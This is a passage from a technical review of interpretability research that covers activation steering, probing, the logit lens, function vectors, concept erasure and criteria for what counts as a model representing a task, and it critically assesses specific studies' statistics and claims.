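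Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. This partly answers the objection that steering along a curve only copies known activations, because the researchers specified the outputs and searched for the activations.

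The answers in all four tasks have a known order, which made the curve easy to lay out. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested the approach on more abstract behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy, where it is unclear what the intermediate points would be. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes one obstacle by learning the surface from the activations without concept labels.

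### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *c* and evidence *x*, it gives

P(c | x) / P(not c | x) = [P(c) / P(not c)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | not c)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is how much more likely the evidence is if *c* is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

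log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

Suppose a model encodes the log posterior odds linearly, as w · h + b. As with any linear probe's score, adding αv to h then changes the log odds by α(w · v), whatever evidence the prompt contains. Changing the prior would have the same effect, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior and the examples in a prompt as evidence.

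For example, a prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 and log odds of −4.6. Steering that adds 2.3 to the log odds multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability to about 9%. Examples that add another 2.3 multiply the odds by ten again and raise the probability to about 50%. The first step adds eight percentage points and the second adds 41, although both steps are the same size in log odds. A small change in steering or in the number of examples can therefore have a sudden, large effect on behaviour.

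In one of Bigelow and colleagues' tasks, the model has to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The examples in the prompt swap the labels, so a sentence about rising profits might be labeled "negative". The hypothesis that the labels have new meanings starts with a low prior, and each example is evidence for it. The steering vector is the average activation with swapped labels minus the average activation with ordinary ones. They then measure the probability the model gives to the swapped label.

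Their full formula, for *N* examples and steering strength α, is

log posterior odds = aα + b + gN^s

Here *b* is the log prior odds without steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *g* and *s* describe how quickly the evidence adds up. If every example were equally informative and independent of the others, Bayes' rule would give *s* = 1. Bigelow and colleagues allow a smaller *s* to match earlier findings that language models gain less and less from each additional example.

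Their main experiments used yes-or-no questions about five personality traits and attitudes, such as the belief that life has no meaning. For each one, they fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, *g* and *s* to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples. To test the formula, they held out up to three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the remaining data.

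On these held-out strengths, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 for both Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B version. It was 0.96 on the task with swapped labels and 0.87 on traits that the model already tended to express. The formula can also predict how many examples it takes to raise the probability to 50% at a given strength, with a correlation of 0.97.

Four numbers summarise 725 results impressively well, but most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths that the researchers used for fitting, on the same questions and with the same vector. The test shows that the formula can fill gaps for a known concept, not that anyone could use it to predict the effect of steering a new one. A correlation also doesn't measure consistent errors, since predictions that were always ten percentage points too low would still have a correlation of 1.

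The word "prior" needs care because the researchers infer *b* from the model's answers and don't measure a separate prior inside the model. The steering term could also stand for a fixed amount of extra evidence. The formula adds the terms together, so both readings predict the same output probabilities, and those probabilities alone can't distinguish them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) looks for more direct evidence by comparing steering with changes that occur naturally in the activations. One test scales a function vector to match the difference that correct examples make compared with shuffled ones.

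The fit to averages may also hide failures on individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random prompts at each setting, and they acknowledge that their formula fits such averages better than the raw data. The theory implies that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount on every input, but Braun, using the same kind of steering vector on another model, found that about a third of inputs moved the wrong way.

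### Where the formula breaks down

The formula implies that very strong steering should make the model almost certain, but when Bigelow and colleagues steered strongly enough, the probability returned to about 50%, even after many examples that should have made the answer clear. The strength at which this happened differed between datasets, and the main analysis covers only strengths below that point. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

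Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. At low strengths, the log odds rose in a straight line, but at higher strengths the line bent and then flattened out. They explain this by supposing that strong steering pushes activations out of the region that the later layers can handle, and they add a factor *D* that shrinks as this happens:

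log odds = (aα + c) × D(α) + b

This formula fits their results well, with R² mostly above 0.95. But with up to nine adjustable parameters, it can easily match a smooth curve, so the fit alone is weak evidence for the explanation. A separate measurement gives the explanation some support. The model's answers were most coherent and relevant with almost no steering and became less so as steering increased in either direction, as one would expect if strong steering disrupted the later layers in general.

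### Can both results be right?

The studies differ first in what their measurements can detect. A yes-or-no answer has only one independent probability, so if that probability is right, the distribution over answers can't be too wide, though steering might damage the representation in some other way. A prediction over a thousand possible numbers can have the right mean and still be too wide, or wrong in many other ways.

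This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the idea of a steady shift in log odds can be applied to numbers as well. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which steering changes the log-probability of every token in this way. If that were also true of Llama 3.2, straight steering should have kept the spread at 100. The log odds of 500 against 400 show why:

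| Predicted distribution (standard deviation 100) | Log odds of 500 against 400 |
|---|---|
| Mean 300 | −1.5 |
| Mean 700 | +2.5 |
| Halfway between these two log odds | +0.5 |
| Mean 500 | +0.5 |

The last two rows agree, as they would for any other pair of numbers, so moving all the log odds halfway would produce exactly the distribution that Sarfati and colleagues wanted. They got a much wider one, so steering can't have moved all the log odds in proportion, unless the model's starting predictions were far from normal in their tails.

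The size of the step is a more promising explanation. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, and going from 300 to 700 covers four standard deviations. The straight-line rule in the yes-or-no experiments also held only for limited strengths. But the two studies measure strength in different units, and nobody has shown that one used smaller steps than the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues take the related view that Bigelow and colleagues' result holds when the model represents the concept along a straight line. This is plausible, but it explains little if researchers decide that a representation was straight only after steering has worked. They need a way to measure curvature before steering.

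*PersonaManifold* (2026), which studies how models represent personas, measures the curvature of a surface by dividing the distance between two points along it by the straight distance between them. For a quarter of a circle, this ratio is 1.57/1.41, or 1.11. The straight and curved paths almost coincided where the surface was nearly flat, but the straight path crossed regions with no observed personas where the surface was strongly curved.

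A direct test would apply both methods to the list of numbers. Researchers could steer the predicted mean from 300 to 310, then to 320 and so on, and check at each step whether the log odds still changed in proportion. If the change was proportional for small shifts and stopped being proportional where the curve bends away from the line, one explanation would fit both results.

### Degrees of emotion in stories

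Lists of numbers are convenient because the right answer is known, but they are very different from ordinary text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or angry the story was from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

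Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations at the end of the story so far, before the model had received the question. The typical error was 0.09 for emotions. R² would be more informative, because how good this error is depends on how much the ratings vary. Still, the result shows that the activations contained graded information about emotion even though the model had not been prompted to look for it.

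Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distance between two emotions in the model's ratings partly predicted the size of these side effects (r = 0.65). The side effects might mean that the steering vector is imprecise, but some of them may result from successfully changing the model's belief, since a reader who became convinced that a story was sadder would probably also rate it as less happy.

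The steering method also mattered. Adding a probe's weights at a single layer had little effect, because later layers corrected the change. *Stories in Space* steered the model successfully by adding them across seven layers. A difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer.

### Editing a graded preference for verbs

Ordinary steering moves every activation by the same amount. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, developed a way to move each vector to a chosen value. (By contrast, *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) keeps one direction and assigns different strengths to different items.)

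Their example is a verb's preference between two constructions, "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Some verbs strongly favour one construction, while others have a weaker preference. People and language models also tend to repeat a construction they have just encountered, an effect called priming.

Zhou and colleagues collected function vectors from Llama-2-13B as it read several sentences with the same verb and construction. Adding one of these vectors to a new sentence made the model favour that construction, at least from layer 15 onwards. They then fitted a regression that predicts a verb's preference from its vectors. If β is the regression's direction, the smallest edit that changes the prediction from its current value to a target is

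edit = (target − current) × β / ‖β‖²

Without an edit, vectors from verbs that prefer "gave a book to her" pushed the model more strongly towards that construction. In one test, the researchers reversed each verb's preference, so that 0.8 became 0.2, and this relationship reversed too. In another, they gave every verb the same extreme preference, and the differences between verbs nearly disappeared. These tests are more convincing than a push in one direction because the outputs followed a pattern of different targets.

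The study has only 22 verbs, so the regression might have learned to recognise each verb instead of its preference. Zhou and colleagues checked this by leaving out one verb at a time. Around layer 10, the predicted preferences for the left-out verbs had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the real ones, so the direction carries general information about preference. At layer 5 this correlation was still weak, although the edits already worked there. Some of their effect at that layer may therefore come from information about particular verbs. The method also assumes a linear encoding, so it could miss a preference that the model stores in another form.

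The study also found information in the function vectors that ordinary steering doesn't seem to use. When a language model reads a priming sentence normally, an unexpected combination of verb and construction has a stronger effect than an expected one. Adding the function vectors didn't reproduce this difference. But a probe could read a measure of how unexpected the combination was, and editing that measure from layer 15 onwards changed the model's preferences as predicted. Zhou and colleagues caution that the measure partly reflects which construction the sentence used, which may partly explain why the probe and the edits worked.

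## Task understanding when reading and steering disagree

Researchers can often decode a property from a model's activations or steer it, but not both, even though one might expect both to work if the model represents that property. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoding works** | Which player owns a piece in Othello-GPT | Whether an answer to a medical question has gone wrong |
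| **Decoding fails** | The capital of a country, in one version of Llama | Anything the model doesn't represent, or represents in a form that both methods miss |

Where a case falls in this table depends on the methods as well as the model. For example, the colour of a piece in Othello-GPT belongs in the bottom row if the decoder is a linear probe and in the top row if the decoder is a small neural network.

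### Function vectors and the logit lens

A function vector comes from worked examples of a task, and adding it to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions, carry a compact version of the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) sets out the recipe:

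1. Give the model prompts with several worked examples, such as words and their opposites, and keep the prompts that it completes correctly.
2. Record the output of every attention head on these prompts and average it.
3. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Insert one head's average output at a time and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
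4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a simpler method, taking the difference of means between 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 without. The study tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, on six models with seven to nine billion weights. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Testing a vector from each template on the other seven gives 56 combinations per task and model, or 4,032 in total.

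The function vectors usually worked almost as well on a new template, so they are not specific to the wording they came from. For antonyms in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 74% on both the original template and the others. The largest drop in that model was for translation into Spanish, from 83% to 66%.

However, every template in the study names its task. The prompts with and without examples both make clear that the model should name a capital, so the difference between them could be something as general as "answer immediately, in one word". The evidence would be more convincing if the vector made the model name capitals when the prompt contained only a country's name. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that earlier function vectors worked on prompts with no information about the task.

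To find out whether the answer was decodable, Nadaf used the logit lens, the same method of applying the output matrix to earlier layers that Billa used:

token scores = W · normalise(h)

*W* is the output matrix, and "normalise" is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. Nadaf called a task decodable if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of examples at the best layer. A task was steerable if the steered model was right more than 10% of the time. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model.

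| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable with the lens** | 58 | 3 |
| **Not decodable with the lens** | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the three and the ten to be reversed. In the most striking case, adding a vector at layer 4 of the base Llama model produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens found it at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

### A vector for the task and a lens for the answer

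Reading and steering measure different things. The lens tests for "Paris", but the researcher adds the same vector to prompts about France, Italy and Peru. A single vector can't contain a different answer for every country, so it must change what the model does with the country's name.

Nadaf confirmed this by applying the output matrix to the function vectors. Even for tasks with over 90% accuracy, the 50 highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated word fragments. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50, depending on the model, were correct answers to any question in the task. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors often contain some information about the range of possible answers, but not enough to reconstruct the vector.

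The measurements also come from different runs of the model. Nadaf's main test applied the lens to activations without the function vector. If the unsteered model isn't about to name a colour, there may be no colour to decode. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the lens decoded an object's colour in 1.2% of cases without steering and in 91.8% once steering had the model performing the task.

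For capitals in Llama, the lens had the right token in its top ten in at most 7.8% of cases, even after steering. This is hard to reconcile with the 88%. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so if the model is about to write "Paris", "Paris" should be near the top of the list. The mismatch likely arises because Nadaf scored the two measurements differently. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens result counted only if the answer's first token was in the top ten for the very next token. Nadaf may also have checked the lens for the wrong form of the token, such as one without a space in front.

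The scoring affects other cases too. Three of the ten steerable-but-not-decodable cases involve naming a word's first letter, and a reply that merely repeats "dog" contains the letter "d". Another involves naming a word's category in the base Llama model, where average steering accuracy was 8.5%, below Nadaf's own threshold. Two of the three decodable-but-not-steerable cases involve reversing the sentiment of a sentence, where the decoder only had to choose between positive and negative, so guessing would easily pass the 10% mark. The count of 10 against 3 is therefore weak evidence about which kind of disagreement is more common.

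As with Billa's measure, a trained linear probe might have found answers that the lens missed, because it can read directions that the output matrix doesn't use. Nadaf checked whether rescaling and shifting each number in the activation would help, and this revealed the answer in only one of 14 cases. (This check covered more cases than the main count.) But this can't move information from one direction to another, and Nadaf didn't train a linear probe.

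Nadaf trained a small neural network on the activations, and it decoded the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the right letter was in the network's top ten predictions 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the lens and 35% for a control network trained on shuffled labels. Nadaf describes the information in these five cases as non-linearly encoded, but a linear probe might have found it too.

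Three of the five remaining cases involve the colours of objects. In these cases, the network had the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time, but so did the control. There are so few colours that a list of the ten most common nearly always includes the right one. The test therefore can't show whether the activations contain the colour of a particular object, so these cases are not evidence that a model can be steered towards information no decoder can find.

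### Failures that a probe detects and steering doesn't correct

The opposite disagreement appears in work on medical questions. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of about 10,000 exam questions ten times, with written reasoning. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the long wrong answers "overthinking". The label means that the model failed on a question it can usually answer, and doesn't identify the cause of the failure.

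Liu recorded the activation at the last token of each finished answer. A linear probe then had to tell overthinking from two other kinds of wrong answer, those due to missing knowledge and those due to faulty logic. It was 71.6% accurate. The paper's abstract gives this as balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on each class, but the body gives it as plain accuracy and reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. The other results support the body. Two thirds of the answers were not overthinking, and the probe recognised 90% of those but only 34% of the overthinking ones:

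plain accuracy ≈ ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 34% = 71%

balanced accuracy ≈ ½ × 90% + ½ × 34% = 62%

Always guessing "not overthinking" would be right 66.7% of the time, and the probe's accuracy is only about five percentage points higher. A probe that separated overthinking from correct answers did better, reaching 81.5% accuracy at its best layer.

Liu then tried to turn failures into correct answers with 29 steering settings that varied in vector, layer and strength. None of them reliably raised accuracy on 1,273 new questions. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions where Liu compared them in full. Adding a direction that all three kinds of failure shared lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

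Each of these tests had about a 20% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points. If the 29 tests were independent, the chance that all of them missed such a gain would be 0.8²⁹, or about 0.15%. The true chance is higher because the tests share a model and mostly the same questions. Liu's results are strong evidence against a large improvement from this kind of steering and weaker evidence against a small one.

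The timing of the probe may explain part of the failure. The probe reads an activation after the model has finished its answer, when the text already contains the mistake. A probe for overthinking that read the activation at the end of the question, before any reasoning, was only 54.4% accurate, where chance is 50%. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model writes, and it could be a consequence of the error rather than its cause. Liu also steered with vectors from the end of the question, with no reliable effect.

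The information is still useful for deciding which answers to trust. A separate probe for whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out answers from the training questions and 0.610 on an independent test set. Liu attributes most of the drop to sampling, which was more random for the training answers. Keeping only the 60% of test answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.635, but required a different prompt, which also changed the answers.

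Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for the same disagreement in a setting where they could check every reasoning step. They trained a model with only three million weights on number puzzles. To reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the model might calculate 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425. It writes out each step and can go back to an earlier one when it reaches a dead end.

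Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the written solution. That high figure is unsurprising, because by then the text usually shows whether the model has reached the target. The probes were also well above chance early in the solution, which is better evidence that the activations carry information about eventual success, though some of that information may just be how hard the puzzle is.

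Nwadike and colleagues tried to make correct answers more likely by using steering vectors built from probe weights, from differences of means and by direct training. None of these consistently helped. In one set of tests on 256 puzzles, the best difference-of-means setting corrected five wrong answers but made four correct ones wrong. Applying probe weights to all 22 attention heads corrected three and made seven wrong.

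A function vector can work for every country because the model already has a procedure for finding capitals, and the vector only has to activate it. In the puzzles, the right move depends on the numbers. Calculating 6 × 75 = 450 in the example above leads to a dead end, but knowing this isn't enough to find the better move, 10 × 50. A fixed vector could improve the answer only if the model already had a better procedure to activate.

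This explanation fits the puzzles better than it fits the medical questions. By Liu's definition, the model answers the medical questions correctly most of the time, so it has a procedure that works. Liu's experiments didn't find a fixed direction that reliably activates that procedure.

### Erasing a direction

Adding a vector shows whether a direction *can* change the output. A necessity test shows whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the direction. The researcher removes the part of every activation that lies along it,

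h' = h − (d · h)d

where *d* is the direction with its length set to one. If the model uses a direction to decide when to refuse a request, erasing the direction should change how often it refuses.

This is a simple form of concept erasure, which means removing information about a concept while changing the rest of the activation as little as possible. *LEACE* sets a stricter standard, under which no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess after the erasure. For a yes-or-no concept, this requires removing at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction linked to the concept, and then reverses the rescaling.

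Even this standard leaves some information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that two groups with equal average scores can still have an AUROC other than 0.5. Suppose one group has four scores of 0 and the other has scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both average 0, but a random score from the first group is higher than a random one from the second 75% of the time.

Liu applied the simple form of erasure to the overthinking direction, although the paper's abstract calls the method LEACE. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, with 131 wrong answers becoming right and 177 right answers becoming wrong. Erasing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points.

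If the direction carried only a signal of failure, erasing it should not have harmed correct answers. The harm suggests that correct reasoning also depends on something along this direction. The vectors for the three kinds of failure were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, so the overthinking vector is mostly a general difference between right and wrong answers. Liu favors the interpretation that the failure signal shares a direction with the computation that produces the answer, so adding to that direction or erasing it would disturb both. Liu also allows for a simpler possibility, in which there is no separate failure signal and the direction is part of correct reasoning.

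There are reasons to treat the 3.6-point effect cautiously. In activations with 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the variance. A difference between group averages probably accounts for more, so erasing it would disturb the activations more, whatever it encoded. Control directions with the same variance would be a fairer comparison. Ranking against ten controls can't give a *p* below 1/11, or about 0.09. Liu reports a *p* below 0.02, which seems to rely on an assumption about how the effects of erasing random directions are distributed. A variant of the erasure that adjusted for variation within each group led to a drop of 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

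A necessity test can also miss a feature that the model does use. Suppose the model uses only the first number in an activation, and the second reflects a confound, such as a formal writing style. If the examples with the property are also more formal, the difference of means between examples with and without the property might be (1, 3). A new input that has the property but not the formal style might have the activation (1, 0). Erasing the direction of (1, 3) turns this into (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of the first number. The behaviour would hardly change, although the model depends on that number and a better-chosen vector would have erased it.

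Later layers might also rebuild the erased information from other parts of the activation or from other token positions. This is one reason to erase at every layer, as *LEACE* did to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

### What would count as understanding a task

As with the map of Toronto, carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, a point that *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also makes. Harding proposes three criteria for representation and turns each into a test:

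- **Information.** A probe can predict the property on new inputs.
- **Use.** Reducing this information makes the model's output worse in the expected way, while information about other properties stays about the same.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activation can be wrong about the input. If it is, correcting it should improve the output.

Erasure, like steering, has to change the output in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Erasing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model switches to "was", the edit has changed something other than number. Harding also requires that no plausible probe can recover the information after erasure, because the model may read it differently from the one probe that a researcher trained.

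Yetman objects that Harding's criteria make explanations less general by defining representation relative to a particular task. He also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because he thinks representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

An example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives Harding some support on the second point. One part of a network tracks whether two faces show the same expression. If it treats two different expressions as the same, that error helps explain why the network produces the wrong label. Correcting the error is also a practical test, whether or not it belongs in a definition of representation. Yetman's first point matters more for judging whether a model understands, since a representation that helped with only one kind of prompt would be poor evidence that the model understands anything.

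Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more generality. They study belief, looking for something inside the model that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and use is similar to Harding's use criterion. Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers.

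In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts and had been trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but was not truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite a study by Marks and Tegmark in which the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

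These criteria can apply to tasks as well as beliefs. A model that understands capital cities should give consistent answers to both "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?" *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* applies a related test to steering. It tries to build a function vector for understanding negated sentences and measures how well the vector works on negated sentences that were not among the examples.

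### What the model learned and what the probe learned

Before applying these criteria, a researcher has to know that the information came from the model, because a probe that receives a record of the input might compute the property itself. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

A language model with 350 million weights was trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, using commands such as "move" and "turn left". Each program came after five pairs of grids, which showed the robot's world before and after the program ran. The training text never showed the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems.

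Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle after each command the model wrote. If the probes succeed, the model could be tracking the robot, or its activations could encode only the starting grids and the commands, with the probe having learned to execute the commands itself.

To separate these explanations, they kept the activations but changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, the changes are more drastic. For example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They reran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states. If the activations contained only a list of commands, a probe should learn to predict the new states about as easily as the original ones. The table gives the probes' combined accuracy on the three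 properties, in percent.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Drastic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Neural network, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Neural network, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, so a bare list of commands can't explain all of the original accuracy. But the differences are small compared with the accuracies. The linear probe still scores 53.1% under meanings the model never encountered, so its score of 63.2% with the real meanings, taken by itself, greatly overstates the evidence that the model tracks the robot. The larger neural network loses less accuracy than the linear probe in both versions, as one would expect if it is better able to work out the robot's state from the commands.

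An ordinary control task couldn't have tested this, because its random labels would also destroy the way commands combine into a program. One could object that the new meanings are just harder to learn, which is plausible for the drastic changes but less so for swapping left and right, which mirrors the robot's path when no obstacles are in the way. Someone who knew the real path could work out much of the mirrored one, so this comparison may underestimate what the model learned.

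Jin and Rinard call their method an intervention, but they changed the probe's labels, not the model's activations. They found that the linear probe's accuracy rose with the model's success at writing programs during the second half of training (R² = 0.90). Many things improve together during training, so this correlation doesn't show that the model uses the robot's state to choose commands.

### The cases against the criteria

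The table applies the criteria to the four main cases. The last column combines coherence and uniformity.

| Case | Information | Use | Correcting the activation helps | Holds across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors | The lens often finds the answer, but no probe tested for the task | Adding the vector works, but Nadaf didn't erase it | Not tested | Yes, across templates |
| Overthinking on medical questions | Modest | Erasure does harm, but perhaps by removing something else | No gain from fixed vectors | Partly, from medicine to science |
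| Correctness in number puzzles | Strong by the end of the solution | Steering changes the output without a consistent pattern | No consistent gain | Partly |
| State of the robot | Yes, beyond a list of commands | Not tested | Not tested | Programs for one kind of grid only |

For the medical questions, it is unclear whether the model uses the overthinking signal, because Liu measured the effect of erasure on overall accuracy. A general drop in accuracy doesn't show what the edit removed. Under Harding's standard, a researcher would first say which answers should change if the model uses the signal, then check that other information survived the edit. The evidence that the signal generalizes beyond medicine is a little stronger. A probe trained on medical questions had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% on science and mathematics questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

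The steering failures are not necessarily evidence against representation. Harding's test checks whether correcting an activation improves the answer, so it applies only when the activation misrepresents something. If an activation correctly represents that an attempt is failing, steering it towards "succeeding" makes it false. In the number puzzles, a model that treated a dead end as promising might keep pursuing it.

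A better test would therefore push the activation towards "dead end" when the target is still within reach. A model that uses this information should then backtrack unnecessarily, without improving its answers. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how often the model backtracked, but with no common pattern across their interventions. Their probes also suggest that the model has no single direction for correctness. The directions for "the target is still within reach" and "the final answer will be right" had cosine similarities of only about 0.5 even in the attention heads, where they were most similar.

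Of these cases, function vectors offer the most promising evidence about a task. Todd and colleagues' method gives better evidence than Nadaf's that the model uses these vectors, because it selects attention heads by their effect and inserts the outputs they normally produce. It shows that these outputs can trigger the task, but not that the model needs them. To test whether it does, researchers could leave the worked examples in the prompt, erase the function vector from the activations, and check whether the model stops performing this task but can still perform others. They could then replace the vector with one for a different task, such as translating English into Spanish. If the activation represents the task, a model that has just read a list of countries and their capitals should respond to "France" with "Francia".

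## What non-linear probes and interventions add

Non-linear probes can read features that linear probes miss, and non-linear interventions can change those features. But their success is harder to interpret, because the probe or intervention may be computing something that the model never computes.

### Probes that do the computation themselves

The simplest non-linear probe is a neural network with one hidden layer:

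score = v · ReLU(Uh + c) + b

Each row of the matrix *U* works like a separate linear probe, ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the last step takes a weighted sum of what remains.

Two hidden units are enough to read the colour of an Othello piece from an activation that contains only ownership *o* and turn *t*, each +1 or −1:

score = ReLU(o + t) + ReLU(−o − t) − 1

This gives +1 for every black piece and −1 for every white one. But the probe itself computes the exclusive-or, so it would score perfectly even if the model never computed a piece's colour.

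The more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about what the model has computed. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a non-linear probe with 100 hidden units has about 410,000. If a powerful probe with plenty of data can't find a property, that is better evidence of the property's absence than a linear probe's failure. It still isn't proof, because ordinary non-linear probes also failed on the onion representations.

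### The information-theoretic argument

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should nevertheless use the most accurate probe they can train. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount that an activation *h* reveals about a label *T*:

I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

The mutual information between a label T and an activation h is H(T) − H(T | h), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | h) exactly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than it. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the probe on BERT's activations had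 a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carried an estimated 3.38 bits or more of information about the part of speech. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task, because information theory doesn't distinguish the two.

The same argument undermines probing itself. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, along with everything it reveals about grammar. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, so the activations contain exactly as much of that information as the sentence does. The assumption of distinct activations is mild and just as plausible for an untrained network. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on a trained model, an untrained one and the raw text, and its score would measure how ambiguous the language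 is rather than anything about the model.

Real probes are far from perfect, as experiments in the same paper show. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever the context. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, but in six of the 11 languages the estimate for BERT was no higher. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Most likely, the probes had too few examples to learn to extract all the information.

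This supports the main reply to the argument, that probing should measure how easy information is to extract. An encrypted book contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. A model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract, so information that only an enormous decoder could recover is unlikely to affect the output. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

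Researchers have proposed several ways to decide how complex a probe may be, including control tasks, plots of accuracy against the probe's complexity, and measures of how concisely a probe can describe the labels. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) says the question was never settled. Allowing only linear probes isn't an obvious answer either, because a model's own layers are non-linear and could easily compute the two-unit formula above. One could limit the probe to what a single layer of the model can compute, but the model may still not perform the computation that the probe learns.

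### Editing one coordinate of a non-linear map

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, describes a general way to edit features that don't lie along a direction:

h' = f⁻¹(f(h) + αe₁)

The edit has three steps:

1. An invertible function *f* converts the activation into the same number of new coordinates.
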